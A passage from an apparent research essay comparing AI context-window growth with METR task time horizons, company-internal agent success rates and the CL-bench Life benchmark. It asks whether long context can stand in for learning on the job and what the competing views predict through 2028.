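| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million |
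| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1.05 million |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million |

The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo come from Patel, the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro from Epoch, and the one for Astra from OpenAI. Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input.

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo, context windows grew about 3.4-fold a year. Growth came near Epoch's rate of 30-fold a year only in the nine months between Claude's 100,000-token window and Gemini 1.5 Pro's million-token window, when it was about 22-fold a year. After that, the leading models stayed at or below a million tokens. Had windows kept growing 30-fold a year from February 2024, they would have passed ten billion tokens by November 2026, the length Epoch asked its readers to imagine. Even doubling every year would have taken them to nearly seven million by then.

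Even Fern's ten million tokens only match what Meta had advertised for Llama 4 in April 2025. The trend failed within about a year as a forecast of what the leading companies would sell.

Epoch's other claim, that models were getting much better at using their contexts, held up much better. In late 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that any model could use more than a few hundred thousand tokens. Reinforcement learning on long inputs had barely begun, so if usable length had not improved in 2026, forecasters would have had good reason to drop the claim. It improved a great deal, as the year's gains on MRCR and GraphWalks showed.

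That removes one reason to think context can't substitute for learning on the job, but it doesn't show that context can. A million usable tokens holds ten days of Epoch's text record, which is consistent with Amodei's description of a million tokens as days of human learning. Patel asked about a much longer period, six months.

### Agents' tasks grew longer anyway

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people and then estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50 percent time horizon (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent usually finishes much faster than a skilled person would.

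| Model | Release | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The figures for 2025 up to GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, and those for the two Claude models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last figure is looser and comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which takes it from The Information, along with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

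From GPT-5 to Astra, the maximum input OpenAI's models accept grew by a factor of 3.4, while the length of task they could complete grew about 17-fold. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Astra reached roughly 40 hours in September, with a window hardly longer than Gemini's in early 2024. A forecast that tied task length to window length would have been far too low.

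*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's figures from early 2026, linked the growth to reinforcement learning. It estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training used a sizable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year, so no slowdown had appeared by November.

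Several things make the comparison between windows and tasks hard to interpret:

- **The tasks leave out what long context is for.** METR designs them to be self-contained and times people who come to them with little background. It compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. Months of accumulated understanding would help very little, so the results can't show whether a model could replace it.
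- **Harnesses hide the window.** An agent that compacts its history or keeps notes can work through far more text than its window holds.
- **Usable length rose.** Advertised windows barely moved after 2024, but models used them much better, so context may have contributed to the gains after all.
- **The measurements of long tasks are rough.** Cotra gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it was then using.

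The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) also changed its task suite in January and re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, so the series mixes old and new tasks. In addition, the same proportional increase in horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Every model in the table has a horizon longer than 30 minutes, so this affects the early history of the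 trend more than the last two years.

METR doesn't count searching ten million words for a few details as a long task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide the work. By that standard, much of the work that long context windows are marketed for consists of many short tasks.

### Benchmarks and a company's own work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. To design an evaluation that METR's researchers would want to use, a model needs to know what they have already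 tried and what they care about, which is close to what Patel's editors know about him. It also needs taste, which it might lack however much it had read. The results don't show whether the models failed for lack of this knowledge, taste or both.

METR (2026) had noticed a similar weakness in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and one open-ended research task. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but on the research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

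OpenAI's figures on its own staff's work show a bigger gap. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of how often its agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents that complete week-long benchmark tasks still failed more than half of the four-hour tasks inside the company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark extrapolations badly overstate what AI does at work. He estimates that, for the same models at 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. But he derives the extrapolated lengths from a different capability index rather than from METR's tests of those models, and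 some tasks in the internal data may have been impossible for anyone.

This gap is the best evidence for Patel's side, since benchmark designers supply background that agents don't get in a workplace. But lack of background can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models, though both kinds of task take place in the same company with the same documents. The internal success rates also at least doubled in seven months, so whatever holds agents back at work is diminishing quickly.

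### Misreading a short context

If context is to replace months on the job, models have to learn from the untidy records people leave behind. *CL-bench Life*, a benchmark that Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University published in April 2026, tests this with 405 tasks based on records such as group chats, personal notes, bank statements and fitness logs. In one task, the model has to work out the final date, venue and attendees of a book club dinner from a long group chat in which members change their minds several times.

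The records average 19,400 tokens, and the longest has about 171,000. They contain everything the model needs, so it doesn't have to search elsewhere. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the ten models, at 19.3 percent, and the average was 13.8 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 1.7 percent when given the question without the records, which confirms that the tasks require reading them.

These scores understate how well the models read, because a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of about 13 yes-or-no requirements. A model with an independent 88 percent chance of meeting each requirement would solve only 19 percent of tasks. When the threshold was lowered to 60 percent of the requirements, GPT-5.4 passed about 77 percent of tasks. An assistant that gets most of a record right is useful, but someone who knows the job still has to check its work each time.

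Length didn't explain the failures. Without reasoning, several models did worse on longer records, but with reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 got its best result, 23.1 percent, on records above 32,000 tokens. In 76 to 84 percent of failures, depending on the model, the model used the relevant information but misunderstood it or combined it wrongly. In 35 to 45 percent, it left out something relevant. Many answers had both errors.

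In one workplace group chat, Alice set up the channel and its rules, but Clara made the final decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook Alice for Clara's boss, and so got the rest of the reporting lines wrong. An employee would learn in the first week that Clara had the final say, mostly by watching what happens when people disagree.

These results are hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark that models are very good at learning within their context. The kind of learning may explain the difference. Models sort new examples almost perfectly after seeing many labelled ones, a task with a clear pattern and a right answer, unlike working out who really makes the decisions. A window of 35 million tokens would hold a year of evidence about who makes the decisions, but the extra length alone would not help a model that misreads 20,000 tokens of it. The tests predate Astra and the Claude 5 models, however,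 and MRCR scores rose very fast once developers worked on them.

### What each view predicts through 2028

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he had a hunch, at about 50/50, that within one to three years an AI would match a human editor with six months on the job. He put the chance of it happening within ten years at 95 percent or more. The three-year window ends in early 2029, and most of it falls within the next two years.

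If context is the route, leading companies should sell windows well above a million tokens by then, because six months of text alone takes about 12 million. Windows would reach that size in about two years at the pace of 2020 to 2023, and in less than one at Epoch's pace. Scores on tests like *CL-bench Life* should climb as steeply as MRCR scores did. An agent with six months of an office's records in its window should clearly outperform the same agent with only the last week's. That comparison would be the most direct test of the idea, but no company has published it.

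On Patel's view, context windows may get longer and retrieval scores may improve, but this won't help much where the important knowledge isn't written down. Programming would stay far ahead of jobs like video editing, and agents would keep performing like talented new hires, doing better on benchmark tasks than on a company's own work. If the gap in OpenAI's figures closed while windows stayed near a million tokens, both men would have been wrong about how much long context matters.

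That outcome is quite possible. If task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 to 4 months, the best agents will complete tasks of 2,600 to 4,100 human hours by late 2028, or about one to two working years. A person who spends a year on a project learns most of what matters about it while doing it, so an agent that could finish such projects would have some substitute for learning on the job, whether in its context window, its notes or its weights. METR would struggle to confirm that agents can complete tasks this long, since it can't easily pay people to spend a year on a test task.

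Amodei could also be right about the date for a reason that has little to do with context. He gave continual learning a good chance of arriving by early 2028, and a model that updated its weights on the job wouldn't need to keep a year of work in its context window.
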